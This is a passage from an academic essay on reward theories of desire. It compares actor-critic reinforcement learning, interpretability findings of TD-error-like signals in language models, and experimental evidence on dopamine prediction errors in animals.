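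Butlin holds that a frozen system is still an agent, because its outputs still result from a history of learning from reward. He considers defining agents by their capacity to learn, which would mean that freezing ends their agency, but prefers to define them by how their outputs come about. A reward theorist who explained desire in the same way, so that the agent's desire for juice consisted partly in its past, would be departing from Schroeder's theory. For Schroeder, whether a creature constitutes something as a reward depends on how it is organised now, and a frozen policy isn't organised to learn from anything.

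He can distinguish pausing the learning from removing it. In Pober's comparison, the bulb and its wiring are presumably still there during a power cut. If an engineer switches learning off with one line of code and can switch it back on, the desire might survive, as Romeo's does while he sleeps, but it doesn't survive if she deletes the critic and the update rules. By this distinction, a copy of only the policy on someone else's computer lacks the desire, because the parts that do the learning are missing.

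In that case, the frozen juice agent is much like the person in an example from Butlin's slides who turns left at a junction because of past conditioning. Unlike continuing to touch something pleasant, turning left doesn't involve evaluating anything. It would be hard to name a difference between the agent's lever press and that left turn, so the deniers seem to be right about this case.

Other trained systems keep more of the machinery. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the world's best players, uses a value network during play. According to Butlin, the network evaluates positions that might arise, and its evaluations affect how likely the program is to make moves that it predicts will lead to them. This requires no reward or learning during the game.

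AlphaGo therefore has an estimate of future success that causes its actions, which Pober's timing argument needed and the juice agent lacked. If the estimate changes, the move may change. On the revised theory, AlphaGo could want to reach a position it rates highly. AlphaGo isn't evidence that an error signal survives training, because the network rates positions but nothing adjusts its ratings by comparing them with what happens later. On the original theory, AlphaGo wants nothing during a match, even though it is searching for a way to win.

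Algorithm distillation, a method developed by Laskin and colleagues, brings reward back into use in another way. They train a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on records of other agents' learning. Each record lists an agent's observations, actions and rewards from its first attempts onwards, and the transformer learns to predict the next action. When it later acts with fixed weights, its input includes its own observations, actions and rewards. Butlin points out that it can connect the rewards with what came before them, and that this affects what it does next.

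Ringer's claim that the model never sees the reward is false of this system, since the reward is part of what it processes. Whether the system meets Butlin's conditions for agency is less clear. He denies that a program trained to imitate a successful agent is an agent, even if the two behave identically, because the imitator's training was insensitive to instrumental value. Laskin's transformer is also an imitator, but it imitates the process of improving and not just a finished policy, so its actions in a new task depend on the rewards it has earned there. Its behavior shows that a trained network can use a reward signal with its weights fixed, but finding out whether it computes a prediction error in doing so requires examining its internal computations.

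### Error signals inside trained language models

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) looked inside Llama 3 70B, a language model they describe as trained only to predict the next token (roughly, the next word). In their main task, Llama played a simple text game. In each round, it chose left or right to move to one of two states, which earned nothing, and then chose left or right again for a reward. The researchers prompted it to maximise reward. It played 100 separate runs of 30 rounds, with random choices in the first seven rounds of each, and often found the best strategy. A smaller version of Llama with 8 billion parameters did no better than chance.

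They then fitted simple learning rules to Llama's choices. A rule that used TD errors and future reward fitted better than one that used only immediate reward (negative log-likelihoods of 2,729 and 2,864, where lower is better). A rule that assumed Llama just repeated its earlier choices fitted worse than chance, at 5,745.

Demircan and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find out whether Llama had anything like the TD error inside it. At each of its 80 layers, Llama represents a token as a list of 8,192 numbers that mixes many different things together. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that learns to rebuild this list from a few active features, which are often easier to interpret than the raw numbers. The researchers looked for features that rose and fell with the TD error of a reinforcement learner in the same task, then switched off the closest matches to see what changed.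 They did the same in two other tasks.

| Task | What Llama did | Correlation with a TD error | Effect of switching the features off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step game | Chose actions to earn reward | 0.58 | Lower rewards, and choices less like those of a TD learner |
| Route through a 5 × 5 grid | Predicted the moves of other learning agents | At least 0.75 for each of four features | Clearly worse predictions |
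| Random walk through a network of places | Predicted the next place | 0.60 | Accuracy fell from 24.3% to 18.9% |

In the first two tasks, switching off the features that matched the error least had little or no such effect, so it is unlikely that the interference itself did the damage. A feature with a correlation of 0.58 accounts for only about a third of the variation in the error. Demircan and colleagues also note that they trained their autoencoders on these tasks, that other language models may differ, and that they don't know how Llama computes the features.

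The three tasks bear on desire in different ways. In the grid task, the errors belonged to the agents whose moves Llama was predicting. A psychologist can track a rat's prediction errors without wanting the rat's food. Similarly, the fact that Llama tracked the agents' errors is no reason to attribute their desires to it.

The random walk had no rewards at all. The learner to which Demircan and colleagues compared Llama there predicts how often the walk will visit each place, with later visits counting for less. Its error is

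δ = 1ₛ + γM(s′) − M(s)

where M(s) is the list of predicted visits from place s, and 1ₛ is a list with a 1 for the present place and 0 for all the others. The equation has the same form as the original TD error, but a record of where the walk is has taken the place of the reward. Nothing in it is better or worse than anything else. So a signal can have the form of a TD error, and do useful work in a trained system, without having anything to do with what the system wants.

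The two-step game comes closest to the juice agent. Llama's own choices earned the reward, and a feature that resembled the error affected its later choices. The reward theorist can fairly call this a learning signal, even though Llama's weights no longer change. The learning lasts only as long as the prompt, though, and it is unclear why the points are a reward for Llama. The obvious explanation is that the prompt included an instruction to maximise them. One could test this by instructing Llama to lose as many points as possible. If the feature then rose whenever Llama lost points, the instruction would determine what counts as reward, and anyone who attributed a desire to Llama would have to say that a sentence in the prompt had created it.

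The result is also awkward for Butlin's view of language models. In his 2022 paper he denies that models trained only to predict text are agents, because their outputs in training never affect their inputs, so they can't learn to exploit such effects. In the game, Llama did learn to make a first choice that earned nothing for the sake of the second. Butlin could reply that Llama still fails his condition because its learning has the function of predicting text, not of promoting reward. That would save his definition, but his reason for thinking that such models must fail it now looks weaker.

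More recent work examines models already trained by reinforcement learning. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) studied language models as they solved maths problems, including several versions of Qwen trained on problems with checkable answers. They treated each partly written answer as a state whose value is the probability that the model will finish with the right answer. They then trained a small network, called a probe, to estimate this value from the model's internal activity. The probe worked about as well when they kept only its most important inputs, under 1% of the total. They call the units that supply these inputs "value neurons".

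In one 7-billion-parameter model, zeroing the top 1% of value neurons in a single early layer reduced accuracy on a set of maths problems from 75.2% to 20.3%, averaged over the four layers tested. Zeroing the same number of random neurons left accuracy at 74.6%. Zeroing value neurons in one of these layers hardly changed the model's recall of facts, with scores on two tests going from 42.6% to 46.2% and from 27.2% to 24.2%.

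To calculate prediction errors, Xu and colleagues split each answer into paragraphs and estimated its value at every break by having the model finish the answer many times from there. If 3 of 10 continuations succeeded when started before a paragraph and 8 of 10 when started after it, the value would rise from 0.3 to 0.8, an error of 0.5 with γ = 1. A second probe learned to predict these errors, again from a small share of the units, which they call dopamine neurons. The activation of one such unit peaked when the model found a crucial step in a problem and dipped when it made a logical mistake.

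The name is stronger than the evidence supports. A probe can find information that the model never uses. Xu and colleagues also trained and tested the probes only on paragraphs with an error above 0.3 or below −0.3, so a probe that merely told good steps from bad ones would have scored well. When they had the model write four candidates for each paragraph and kept the one that the dopamine probe rated highest, average accuracy over three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for a random choice. This is good evidence that the model contains the information, but the researchers' program used it to choose between the candidates.

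Even if the model does use the signal, its errors are unusual because no reward arrives while the model is writing. Until the answer is complete, the error consists entirely of changes in the prospect of success. In Daswani and Leike's terms, the model gets good and bad news but no payout. The signal also doesn't change the weights, so it can't give the model the kind of lasting disposition that Schroeder's theory requires. The value neurons fit Pober's account better, because they resemble an expectation of reward and seem to affect what the model does. However, Xu and colleagues call their causal evidence preliminary and note that some of these neurons may simply have unusually large activity, in which case zeroing them would be destructive whatever they represent.

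A dip in a dopamine neuron's activity might prompt the model to go back and correct its mistake, which would make the neuron part of a learning signal within a single answer. The dip might instead be a by-product of the model tracking its progress on the problem. Telling these apart would require altering the dopamine neurons directly and seeing what the model writes next. Xu and colleagues zeroed the value neurons but not the dopamine neurons.

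## How closely dopamine follows the temporal-difference error

Comparing the actor-critic agent with an animal makes sense only if dopamine neurons signal something close to δ. The evidence that they do is unusually good. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, say the resemblance is likely one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience, confirmed across tasks, species and recording methods. But a burst of activity at a promising moment could also signal reward, surprise or a prediction of reward, and repeating the same observation won't show which. The most useful experiments are those in which these quantities differ.

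### Monkeys and juice

In one task that Schultz and colleagues describe, a monkey got a drop of fruit juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. At first, most dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as it saw the light, and by then the light, rather than the juice, set off the burst. If the monkey made a mistake and no juice came, the neurons' firing fell well below its resting rate when the juice would normally have arrived.

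The agent's temporal-difference errors show the same pattern as the dopamine signal in three rows of the light-and-juice table: on the first trial, after long training, and when the juice does not arrive.

This already excludes some alternatives. If the neurons signalled reward, they would respond to every drop of juice. If they signalled surprise of any kind, they would fire more when expected juice failed to come, not less. Puffs of air to the hand and drops of saline in the mouth didn't set off the burst either. (New stimuli did, but in most cases only for the first few presentations.)

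The dip came more than a second after the light, with no cue in between to mark the time. The juice agent can get the timing right because its designer gave it a separate state for the delay. A monkey's brain must keep track of elapsed time in some other way, and seems to do so quite precisely. According to *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, when a reward is late, dopamine dips at the usual time and then bursts when the reward arrives.

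The match is less close at the level of single neurons. Only 55 to 80% of the neurons showed these responses, and a neuron's firing rate can rise further above its resting level than it can fall below it. *The dopamine circuit as a reward-taxis navigation system* puts the resting rate at about 4 to 5 spikes per second, so a resting neuron fires about once in a fifth of a second, which is roughly the length of a burst. A dip of that length can therefore remove only about one spike, while a burst can add several.

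Niv, Duff and Dayan (2005), in *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning*, worked out how this asymmetry affects averages. Suppose the juice comes on half the trials, so that V(D) stays near 0.5 and the errors at the juice are 0.5 and −0.5 about equally often, with an average of 0. If the neurons showed negative errors at only a sixth of their true size, the average would be about 0.21, and someone who looked only at the averaged recording would think the juice was on the whole better than expected. Errors also move back towards the light from one trial to the next, so the positive errors that are not cancelled produce an average that rises towards the time of the juice. Niv and colleagues point out that an experiment had found such a rise, and that researchers had interpreted it as a signal of uncertainty within each trial.

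So far the comparison has been about whether the dopamine signal rises or falls. *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes a stricter test, in which monkeys worked through a sequence of steps and the chance of reward increased towards the end. The discounted total of future reward was therefore highest in the middle of the sequence. The dopamine responses closely followed the rise and fall in the TD error that this implies, and such a match is much less likely to occur by chance than a match to a burst and a dip.

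### Prediction or error

In the trained agent, the error when the light comes on is 1, but V(L) is also 1, so a dopamine burst at the light could reflect a prediction of reward rather than an error. The distinction matters for theories of desire because Pober places desire in expected reward, not in the error.

Several groups found that dopamine in the striatum, the main region to which dopamine neurons send their signals, can rise slowly over seconds as an animal approaches a reward. Value also rises on the way to a reward, so some of them concluded that dopamine signals value. Kim, Malik and colleagues (2019), in *A unified framework for dopamine signals across timescales*, point out that the temporal-difference error can rise too, so a slow rise doesn't show whether dopamine signals value or the error. Suppose the values of four places on the way to a reward are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8.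 With γ = 1, the errors on the three steps between them are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4.

The error stops tracking the value if someone interferes with the animal's journey. Moving the animal straight from the first place to the last gives an error of 0.7, larger than any on the normal journey, but the value still ends at the usual 0.8. Holding the animal at the third place leaves the value at 0.4 but reduces the error to 0. If the animal covers two places per step, its last step takes the value from 0.2 to 0.8 and gives an error of 0.6 instead of the usual 0.4, but the final value is unchanged.

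Kim and colleagues did this with mice that ran on a wheel, with their heads held still, in front of a picture of a track. The picture moved at a constant speed whatever the mouse did, and the mouse received a drop of water at the end of the track. The researchers recorded calcium, a sign of activity, in the fibres that dopamine neurons send to the ventral striatum, the lower part of the striatum. On ordinary trials the signal rose gradually over three or four seconds. On test trials the researchers made the picture jump ahead along the track, froze it for five seconds or changed its speed.

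| Change to the track | If dopamine signals value | If dopamine signals the error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long jump forward | Steps up to the value of the new place | Large, brief burst | Burst 2.25 times the usual peak |
| Short jump to the same place | Steps up to the same level | Smaller burst | Burst 1.35 times the usual peak |
| Pause | Stays level | Falls to baseline | Fell to baseline, with a burst when the picture moved again |
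| Double speed | Same peak | Higher peak | Higher peak |
| Half speed | Same peak | Lower peak | Lower peak |

The pause alone is weak evidence because, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, a mouse might take it to mean that the trial was over, and then value would fall too. The jumps and changes of speed are much harder to explain by value, and 9 of the 11 mice in the experiment with jumps and pauses showed the pattern that the error predicts. When the researchers fitted both accounts to the recordings, the error fitted far better on the altered trials, but neither was clearly better on the ordinary ones. The version published in 2020 reports the same kind of rise in both the neurons' firing and the dopamine concentration in the striatum, so the rise isn't peculiar to one measurement.

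The rise is still puzzling when these mice are compared with the juice agent. After long training, the agent's error from L to D is 0, and it would be 0 at every step towards a predictable reward if the critic's values were correct. A lasting positive error means that the estimates keep rising faster than they should and that learning doesn't correct them. Mikhael et al. argue that even an unbiased learner will produce such a ramp if it gets sensory feedback along the way. They also predicted from their account that dopamine would show a "bump" in some conditions, which nobody had seen before, and then found one in mice. This successful prediction supports their account better than another fit to old data would, though the simple algorithm now has some extra parts.

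Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, separated prediction from error in another way. They added extra rewards while mice were learning that a cue predicted reward. When the extra rewards came without warning, the dopamine response to the cue became smaller. That makes sense if the response is a temporal-difference error. If the extra rewards raised the value of the wait before the cue from 0 to 0.4, the error when the cue came on would drop from 1 to 0.6. A prediction of the reward that follows the cue would stay at 1, because that reward did not change.

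When a second cue announced the extra juice rewards, the response to the first cue didn't fall. This result is harder to derive, because announced rewards should also give value to the time spent waiting. A model's prediction depends on how it divides the time between trials into states, which the TD equation alone doesn't specify.

### The shift in the middle of learning

For years, recordings did not show the middle column of the light-and-juice table, where the agent's error moves back through the delay toward the light. Experimenters saw the response to the reward shrink and the response to the cue grow, but they saw no response moving back through the delay between them.

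In a 2020 preprint, *A gradual backward shift of dopamine responses during associative learning*, Amo, Yamanaka and colleagues looked for a gradual backward shift in the dopamine response by lengthening the delay between cue and reward. The study was published in 2022. Mice that had never done such a task learned that a smell came before a drop of water, while a fluorescent sensor tracked dopamine in the ventral striatum. Early in training, dopamine during the delay was highest near the end of the delay, and later it was highest right after the smell. The peak moved earlier in every mouse, by about 4 milliseconds per trial. At that speed the peak takes 250 trials to move one second, which helps explain how people could miss the shift.

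The shift was faster in trained mice that learned to expect water after a smell that had previously meant nothing. The shift was harder to see with a new smell, because new smells also caused a small burst at the start, so the moving peak was the second of two. Licking can't explain the shift, because the mice's licking in anticipation of the water peaked almost 0.9 seconds after the dopamine did and didn't move earlier with training.

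Amo and colleagues also used simulations to test whether their slow sensor could have created the effect. Blurring the signal made small moving errors easier to see, but it produced no movement in a learner that waits for the final outcome and never corrects one estimate with the next. A shift through the delay is expected from bootstrapping, so this result is more informative than the signals at the start and end of learning, which are compatible with several algorithms.

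The simple algorithm still may not get the whole course of learning right. In the juice example, any error that disappears at the juice must appear earlier. *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling* reports that in mice the response to a predicted water reward shrank within a single session, while the response to the smell that predicted it took weeks of training to develop. Small errors spread over the delay between the smell and the water could account for some of the difference, and a slow sensor could miss their movement if the delay was short. But the response to the smell also grew much more slowly than the mice's anticipation of the water, which is hard to explain if that response reflects the value the mice had learned.

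### Adding an error that shouldn't be there

All these experiments record dopamine, but they don't show whether it has any effect. In the agent, δ causes learning. If dopamine does the same in animals, forcing a dopamine error signal when there would normally be none should make an animal learn something it otherwise wouldn't.

Blocking is a good way to try this, because the animal has no error from which to learn about the second cue. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, first taught rats that a sound predicted sugar water. They then presented a visual cue together with the sound, followed by the same sugar water. Recordings from other animals in this situation had shown little or no dopamine response to the fully predicted reward. In some of the rats, the researchers had made dopamine neurons sensitive to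 light, a method called optogenetics. They activated these neurons with a one-second train of light pulses just as the sugar water arrived.

The researchers later tested the visual cue alone. On its first presentation, the stimulated rats spent more time at the sugar-water port than either of two comparison groups. One group received the same light pulses but lacked the genetic change that made the pulses work. The other received effective stimulation, but between trials rather than with the sugar water. More dopamine activity therefore wasn't enough without the right timing. The effect wasn't large, and when averaged over three presentations, the difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055).

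In a second experiment, Steinberg and colleagues replaced the sugar water with plain water. The comparison rats soon lost interest in the cue, as expected after a series of negative errors. Rats that received stimulation with the plain water mostly kept responding to it. The next day, without stimulation, they still reached the port faster than the comparison rats, but no longer spent more time in it.

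The stimulation might simply have made the sugar water more rewarding. To check, the researchers stimulated rats while they drank one of two equally popular flavours, and the rats didn't come to prefer it. This is evidence against that explanation, but it fits the algorithm a little awkwardly. Because r is simply added in calculating δ, adding 1 to the error has exactly the same effect on the agent as adding 1 to the reward. An agent that had extra errors with one flavour, and could then choose between the two, should come to prefer that flavour. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* describes an experiment in monkeys that matches this more closely. One picture came before juice, and another came before juice plus stimulation of dopamine neurons. Over 20 to 25 repetitions, the monkeys came to choose the second picture, and their dopamine neurons began to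 respond more strongly to it.

These results concern cues, which the critic evaluates. The actor makes successful actions more likely, and *Optogenetic Mimicry of the Transient Activation of Dopamine Neurons by Natural Reward* reports that in mice, activating dopamine neurons about as briefly as natural reward does is enough to reinforce an action. Together with Steinberg's results, this is strong evidence that dopamine works as a learning signal. It doesn't show that the signal is specifically a temporal-difference error, because the older Rescorla–Wagner rule also predicts that an added error will restore learning in a blocking experiment.

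Only the temporal-difference account requires the burst at the *cue* to act as an error too. Suppose an animal has learned that a light predicts juice, and a tone now comes before the light. When the light comes on, the error is V(L) − V(tone), and this raises the value of the tone even if juice never follows the tone and light together. Psychologists call this second-order conditioning. Suppressing the burst at the light should therefore prevent the tone from gaining value. If the burst were instead a prediction, suppressing it should stop the animal from expecting juice after the light. The juice would then be surprising again, and the light could no longer block learning about other cues.

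Maes and colleagues did both tests in rats in 2020, suppressing dopamine neurons at the start of a cue that the rats already knew. This prevented second-order conditioning but did not affect blocking. The review *Reward prediction error in learning-related behaviors* summarizes the result as showing that these neurons encode the error between prediction and reality, not predictions of reward. On this view, the rat's expectation of food is encoded elsewhere, and the neurons fire in a burst at the cue because that expectation suddenly rises.

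In an experiment in *Dopaminergic and Prefrontal Basis of Learning from Sensory Confidence and Reward Value*, mice looked at a stimulus and chose a side, and the researchers altered dopamine activity either when the stimulus appeared or when the water came. Only the changes made when the water came affected what the mice learned to choose. The temporal-difference algorithm implies the same result, because the agent uses an error to learn about what came before it. The burst at the stimulus comes before the mouse has chosen, so it can't strengthen that choice.

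Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020) report a more worrying result in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*. Stimulating dopamine neurons helped rats link one event with another but gave the cues no value of their own. A temporal-difference error should do the opposite, because it changes only values. Dopamine therefore probably acts as an error signal, but it is less certain that the error is only about reward.

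### Where the critic and the actor would be

An actor-critic agent has two learners that share one error, and neuroscientists have looked for the same arrangement in the brain. In 1995 Andrew Barto, one of the algorithm's inventors, suggested that the basal ganglia, a group of deep brain structures of which the striatum is the largest, might work this way. In the version that became standard, the ventral (lower) striatum is the critic, the dorsal (upper) striatum is the actor, and dopamine neurons send the error to both.

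The idea is attractive partly because dopamine neurons send fibres to both places and the dorsal striatum helps produce movement. But Daphna Joel, Yael Niv and Eytan Ruppin reviewed the models in 2002 and concluded that the proposed basal ganglia circuits for the critic relied on assumptions that conflicted with the known anatomy.

The best-known human evidence is a 2004 study by John O'Doherty and colleagues. People in an MRI scanner learned which choices were likely to bring juice, and in a comparison task they received juice without choosing. Activity in the ventral striatum followed the prediction error in both tasks, whereas activity in the dorsal striatum did so mainly when people were choosing. This roughly matches the division into critic and actor, since an agent that makes no choices needs predictions but no policy. However, MRI measures changes in blood oxygen over several seconds,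 not dopamine itself. The study also shows where an error-like signal occurs, but not that one region stores V and the other stores the policy.

Much better evidence for a critic comes from *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, a 2025 preprint by Campbell, Ra and colleagues. They began without natural rewards. Mice smelled an odour, and on 75% of trials a pulse of light then activated the dopamine fibres in the lateral nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum. Over days of training, the mice's dopamine neurons began to respond to the odour, their activity dipped when the expected pulse didn't come, and they responded less to a pulse that followed the odour than to an unexpected one. These are the three classic signs of a prediction error, but they were small, about 5% of the response to an unexpected drop of water.

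D1 neurons, a type of neuron in the accumbens, had also started to respond to the odour, but they stayed active through the trial instead of firing a burst, and they didn't respond to the dopamine when it came. They behaved like the agent's V rather than its δ.

Campbell and colleagues then tested whether the one signal produces the other. In untrained mice, they switched the D1 neurons on and off in various patterns and measured dopamine. It jumped when the D1 neurons came on and dipped when they went off. During steady activity it settled somewhat *below* its resting level, which rules out a simple response to change. The equation explains why. If no reward arrives and V stays at 1, the error is γ − 1, which is negative whenever γ is less than 1. From the size of the effect the researchers estimated γ at about 0.53 per second, so a reward one second later would count for about half as much.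 (They also cite an earlier study with an estimate of about 0.9, so nobody should lean on the exact figure.)

Another experiment used ordinary drops of water and silenced the accumbens with a drug. The mice's dopamine response to a predicted drop rose sharply, their response to the odour that predicted it fell, and their response to an unpredicted drop stayed about the same. This is what should happen if the accumbens supplies V. When the trained juice agent's values are set to 0, its error at the light falls from 1 to 0, its error at the juice rises from 0 to 1, and its error at unpredicted juice stays at 1.

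This bears on the problem of agents with different rewards but the same errors, because silencing the accumbens is roughly like resetting the critic. An agent that got its reward from the light would have kept its error at the light. The mice behaved more like the original agent, for which the juice is the reward and the light predicts it. The drug reduced the response to the odour without removing it, and the accumbens is surely not the only place that stores expectations, so the experiment doesn't determine the mouse's reward function. But it does show that animal experiments can test for this kind of difference in reward.

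The same preprint reports a result that fits poorly with the other half of the model, in which the dorsal striatum is only an actor. When the researchers stimulated D1 neurons in two parts of the dorsal striatum, dopamine again followed the temporal difference. The juice agent's policy contains preferences among actions, but the algorithm never subtracts one preference from another to compute an error. Perhaps each part of the striatum has something like its own critic for its own kind of prediction. Campbell and colleagues suggest that evolution may have reused one learning mechanism in several circuits.

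Other recent work does support the claim that the error reaches the dorsal striatum. *Reward-reset interval timing drives patch foraging decisions through neural state transitions*, a 2025 study of foraging mice, measured dopamine in the inner part of that region and found larger responses to rewards that came later in a visit to a feeding port, when rewards were less likely. There is less agreement about where the critic is. *Dopamine and the Development of Executive Dysfunction in Autism Spectrum Disorders* uses the same equation for δ and suggests that the critic may be largely in the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. The evidence for an error signal is therefore much stronger than the evidence for where the actor and critic are in the brain.

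### What the reward theories get from the match

Schroeder's theory needs a signal that strengthens or weakens dispositions in light of results. The stimulation experiments matter most to it, because a signal that merely resembled δ in recordings might not change any dispositions. Dopamine in an animal and δ in the agent both bring about learning, at similar moments and for similar reasons. Anyone who defines the reward system by its function, as Pober does, can say that the agent shares part of that system's role. Which part of the striatum does what matters less here, because the role would be the same even if the critic turned out to be in the orbitofrontal cortex.

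The revised theory also requires an expectation of reward. In a mouse, the sustained activity of the D1 neurons could plausibly be that expectation, and it corresponds to V in the agent. But Pober argued for the theory on the grounds that expectation causes action, and the results from Campbell and colleagues give that claim little support. On average, their mice moved their faces more after the odour that announced a pulse, but the changes in dopamine appeared even in mice whose movements didn't detectably change. Those mice seem similar to the juice agent, whose critic can predict a large reward without affecting the agent's use of the lever.

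The match between δ and dopamine concerns only what happens after a reward arrives. The monkeys got juice, some of the mice got only a pulse of light in the brain, and the agent gets a number from a rule its designer wrote. The error follows from the reward r in the same way in all three, so even a perfect match would not settle whether the source of r matters.

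## Dopamine findings that the temporal-difference account does not cover

Dopamine activity does not fully match δ, and some mismatches matter more than others for the comparison with artificial agents. If dopamine neurons carry many temporal-difference errors rather than one, a programmer can give the agent many errors too. But the agent and the animal no longer share the signal that motivated the comparison if the neurons carry something else entirely.

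### Many errors instead of one

The juice agent has one critic and one error. In 2020 Will Dabney and colleagues proposed that the brain has many critics, which differ in how much they learn from good and bad surprises.

Suppose a drop of juice worth 1 comes on half of all trials. A critic that learns equally from positive and negative errors settles at about 0.5. An optimistic critic, which learns three times as much from positive errors, settles at about 0.75, where the rise after a drop (3 × 0.25) balances the fall after no drop (0.75). A pessimistic critic, which learns three times as much from negative errors, settles at about 0.25. If the animal then gets half a drop, worth 0.5, the first critic has no error, the optimistic one has an error of −0.25 and the pessimistic one has an error of 0.25.

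Dabney and colleagues gave mice rewards of seven sizes and found that some rewards made certain dopamine neurons fire more and other neurons fire less. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports a related pattern in the anterior cingulate cortex of primates. Single neurons there differed in how much value they predicted, and these differences correlated with how the neurons scaled positive and negative errors.

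Artificial agents already use this method, and it improves their performance, so the finding doesn't undermine the comparison. It also helps Pober's case somewhat. The juice agent's single critic can't distinguish juice worth 1 on half the trials from juice worth 0.5 on every trial, but a set of unequal critics can, because their estimates all settle at 0.5 only in the second case. Such an agent keeps some record of how good the juice is as well as how likely it is. But if the designer permanently locks the juice away, every critic's estimate falls to 0, so on the revised theory the agent still stops wanting juice just because it can't get any.

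Critics can also differ in how far ahead they predict reward. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that dopamine in rats reflects errors over long horizons in the ventral striatum and over much shorter ones in the outer part of the dorsal striatum. Paul Masset and colleagues reported in 2025 that individual dopamine neurons in mice also discount the future at different rates. A three-step delay reduces the value of juice to 73% when γ = 0.9 and to 12.5% when γ = 0.5. If desire is expected reward, an animal with both discount rates wants the same juice both a lot and a little, and Pober would have to explain which horizon sets the strength of the desire. Arpaly and Schroeder don't have this problem, because the juice has its full value when it arrives, whatever the discount rate.

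Dopamine neurons also respond to different things. As a mouse makes its way through a virtual maze, one neuron may respond to its position and another to objects on its left, though nearly all respond to the reward at the end. One explanation is that each neuron handles the part of the error that comes from one feature of the situation. If the value of a state is a weighted sum of N features, V(s) = Σwᵢφᵢ(s), then the neuron for feature i would signal

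δᵢ = r/N + wᵢ[γφᵢ(s′) − φᵢ(s)]

These partial errors add up to exactly the original δ. A recording from thousands of neurons at once would look like the textbook error, while a recording from one of them could look like a response to an object. The explanation can fit many patterns, but it does make a prediction about a maze task in which mice had to turn towards the side with more towers. Neurons that respond to towers on the left should respond more when a new tower makes reward more likely, and on average they did.

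### Errors about things other than reward

In each of these proposals, dopamine still signals errors about reward. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether dopamine also signals errors about events that have no value. The study used sensory preconditioning, in which a rat learns that one neutral cue follows another before either is paired with reward. Dopamine in both the nucleus accumbens and the dorsal striatum tracked the rats' errors in predicting the neutral cues. Later, when a cue did lead to reward, dopamine tracked errors in predicting the reward. This fits the earlier finding by Sharpe and colleagues that dopamine stimulation linked events without making the cues valuable.

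Gardner, Schoenbaum and Gershman, in *Rethinking dopamine prediction errors*, had already suggested a way to keep the algorithm's form. They proposed that the animal also predicts the sensory features of future events, and that dopamine signals errors in those predictions as well as in predictions of reward. The equation is like the one for Llama's random walk, where the occurrence of an event replaced the reward. The reward error is then one part of a broader signal, and the juice agent computes only that part.

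This is compatible with the reward theories if they specify which part of the signal matters. Surprising a rat with a click does not in itself reward it. An error that only improves predictions about clicks is like the error in the weather critic that had no actor, where nothing determined whether the critic wanted sun or dreaded it.

In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained mice to go to a port on the left or the right depending on whether a sound was high or low. In the tail of the striatum, at its back end, dopamine rose when a mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording site, and hardly responded to the water it earned. The researchers argue that this dopamine carries an action prediction error, which is the difference between what the mouse did and how strongly it predicted doing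 it, regardless of whether water follows. If the mouse predicts a left turn with a strength of 0.5 and turns left, the error is 0.5. After many repetitions, the prediction might be 0.99 and the error 0.01.

Several results support this interpretation over the view that the signal simply reflects movement. The signal shrank as the mice learned the task, even after the researchers accounted for changes in speed and turning angle. It was smaller when a mouse had made the same choice the last time it heard that sound, and it grew when white noise replaced a familiar sound. Unexpectedly large or small rewards didn't alter it.

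Greenstreet and colleagues then stimulated the release of this dopamine as mice made their choices. Over the session, the mice came to favour the side paired with stimulation, but the stimulation didn't change their choice on the trial where it occurred. The mice also didn't seek out or avoid a place where they received it. So here dopamine strengthened a disposition, apparently without making anything attractive.

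A learner with only this value-free signal can't master the task, because it starts by going left and right equally often and then reinforces that pattern. In simulations, an actor-critic found the right answers and the value-free learner gradually copied them, which made learning faster. The mice showed signs of a similar handover. Silencing neurons in the tail of the striatum had no significant effect early in training, but had a consistent effect once the mice were choosing correctly about 65% of the time.

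A reward theory of desire has to specify which learning signals count as rewards. If any signal that strengthens dispositions counted, an unexpected left turn would be a reward for the mouse, and the mouse would want to turn left for its own sake. Arpaly and Schroeder can avoid this by requiring that the signal strengthen dispositions in light of their results. The actor-critic's δ meets this requirement, but an action prediction error does not, because it depends only on what the animal did and what it predicted it would do. The reward system then can't simply be the dopamine system, since some dopamine neurons seem to serve a different kind of learning.

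### Learning backwards from rewards

Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) reject the temporal-difference account altogether. In *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, they defend ANCCR ("adjusted net contingency for causal relations"), a model their laboratory proposed in 2022. In this model, an animal that gets a reward looks back at what came before it, and dopamine marks the events whose causes are worth learning.

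Suppose a light comes on 100 times, juice follows it 10 times, and juice never comes without the light. Looking forward from the light, the chance of juice is 10%. Looking back from the juice, the chance that the light came first is 100%. According to ANCCR, the animal stores the backward figure and works out the forward one with Bayes' rule:

P(juice | light) = P(light | juice) × P(juice) / P(light)

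Here that gives 1 × 10/100 = 0.1. The ratio at the end compares how often juice and light occur overall.

The two accounts differ over what happens when the juice stops. In the juice agent, V(L) and V(D) fall to 0, and the critic has to relearn both values if the juice returns. In ANCCR, the animal looks back only when it gets juice, so without juice the backward memory survives and only the estimated rate of juice falls. Real animals usually relearn quickly when the juice returns, which the simple critic can't explain. Temporal-difference theorists usually explain the quick relearning by supposing that the animal treats the period without juice as a separate hidden context and keeps the old values for later.

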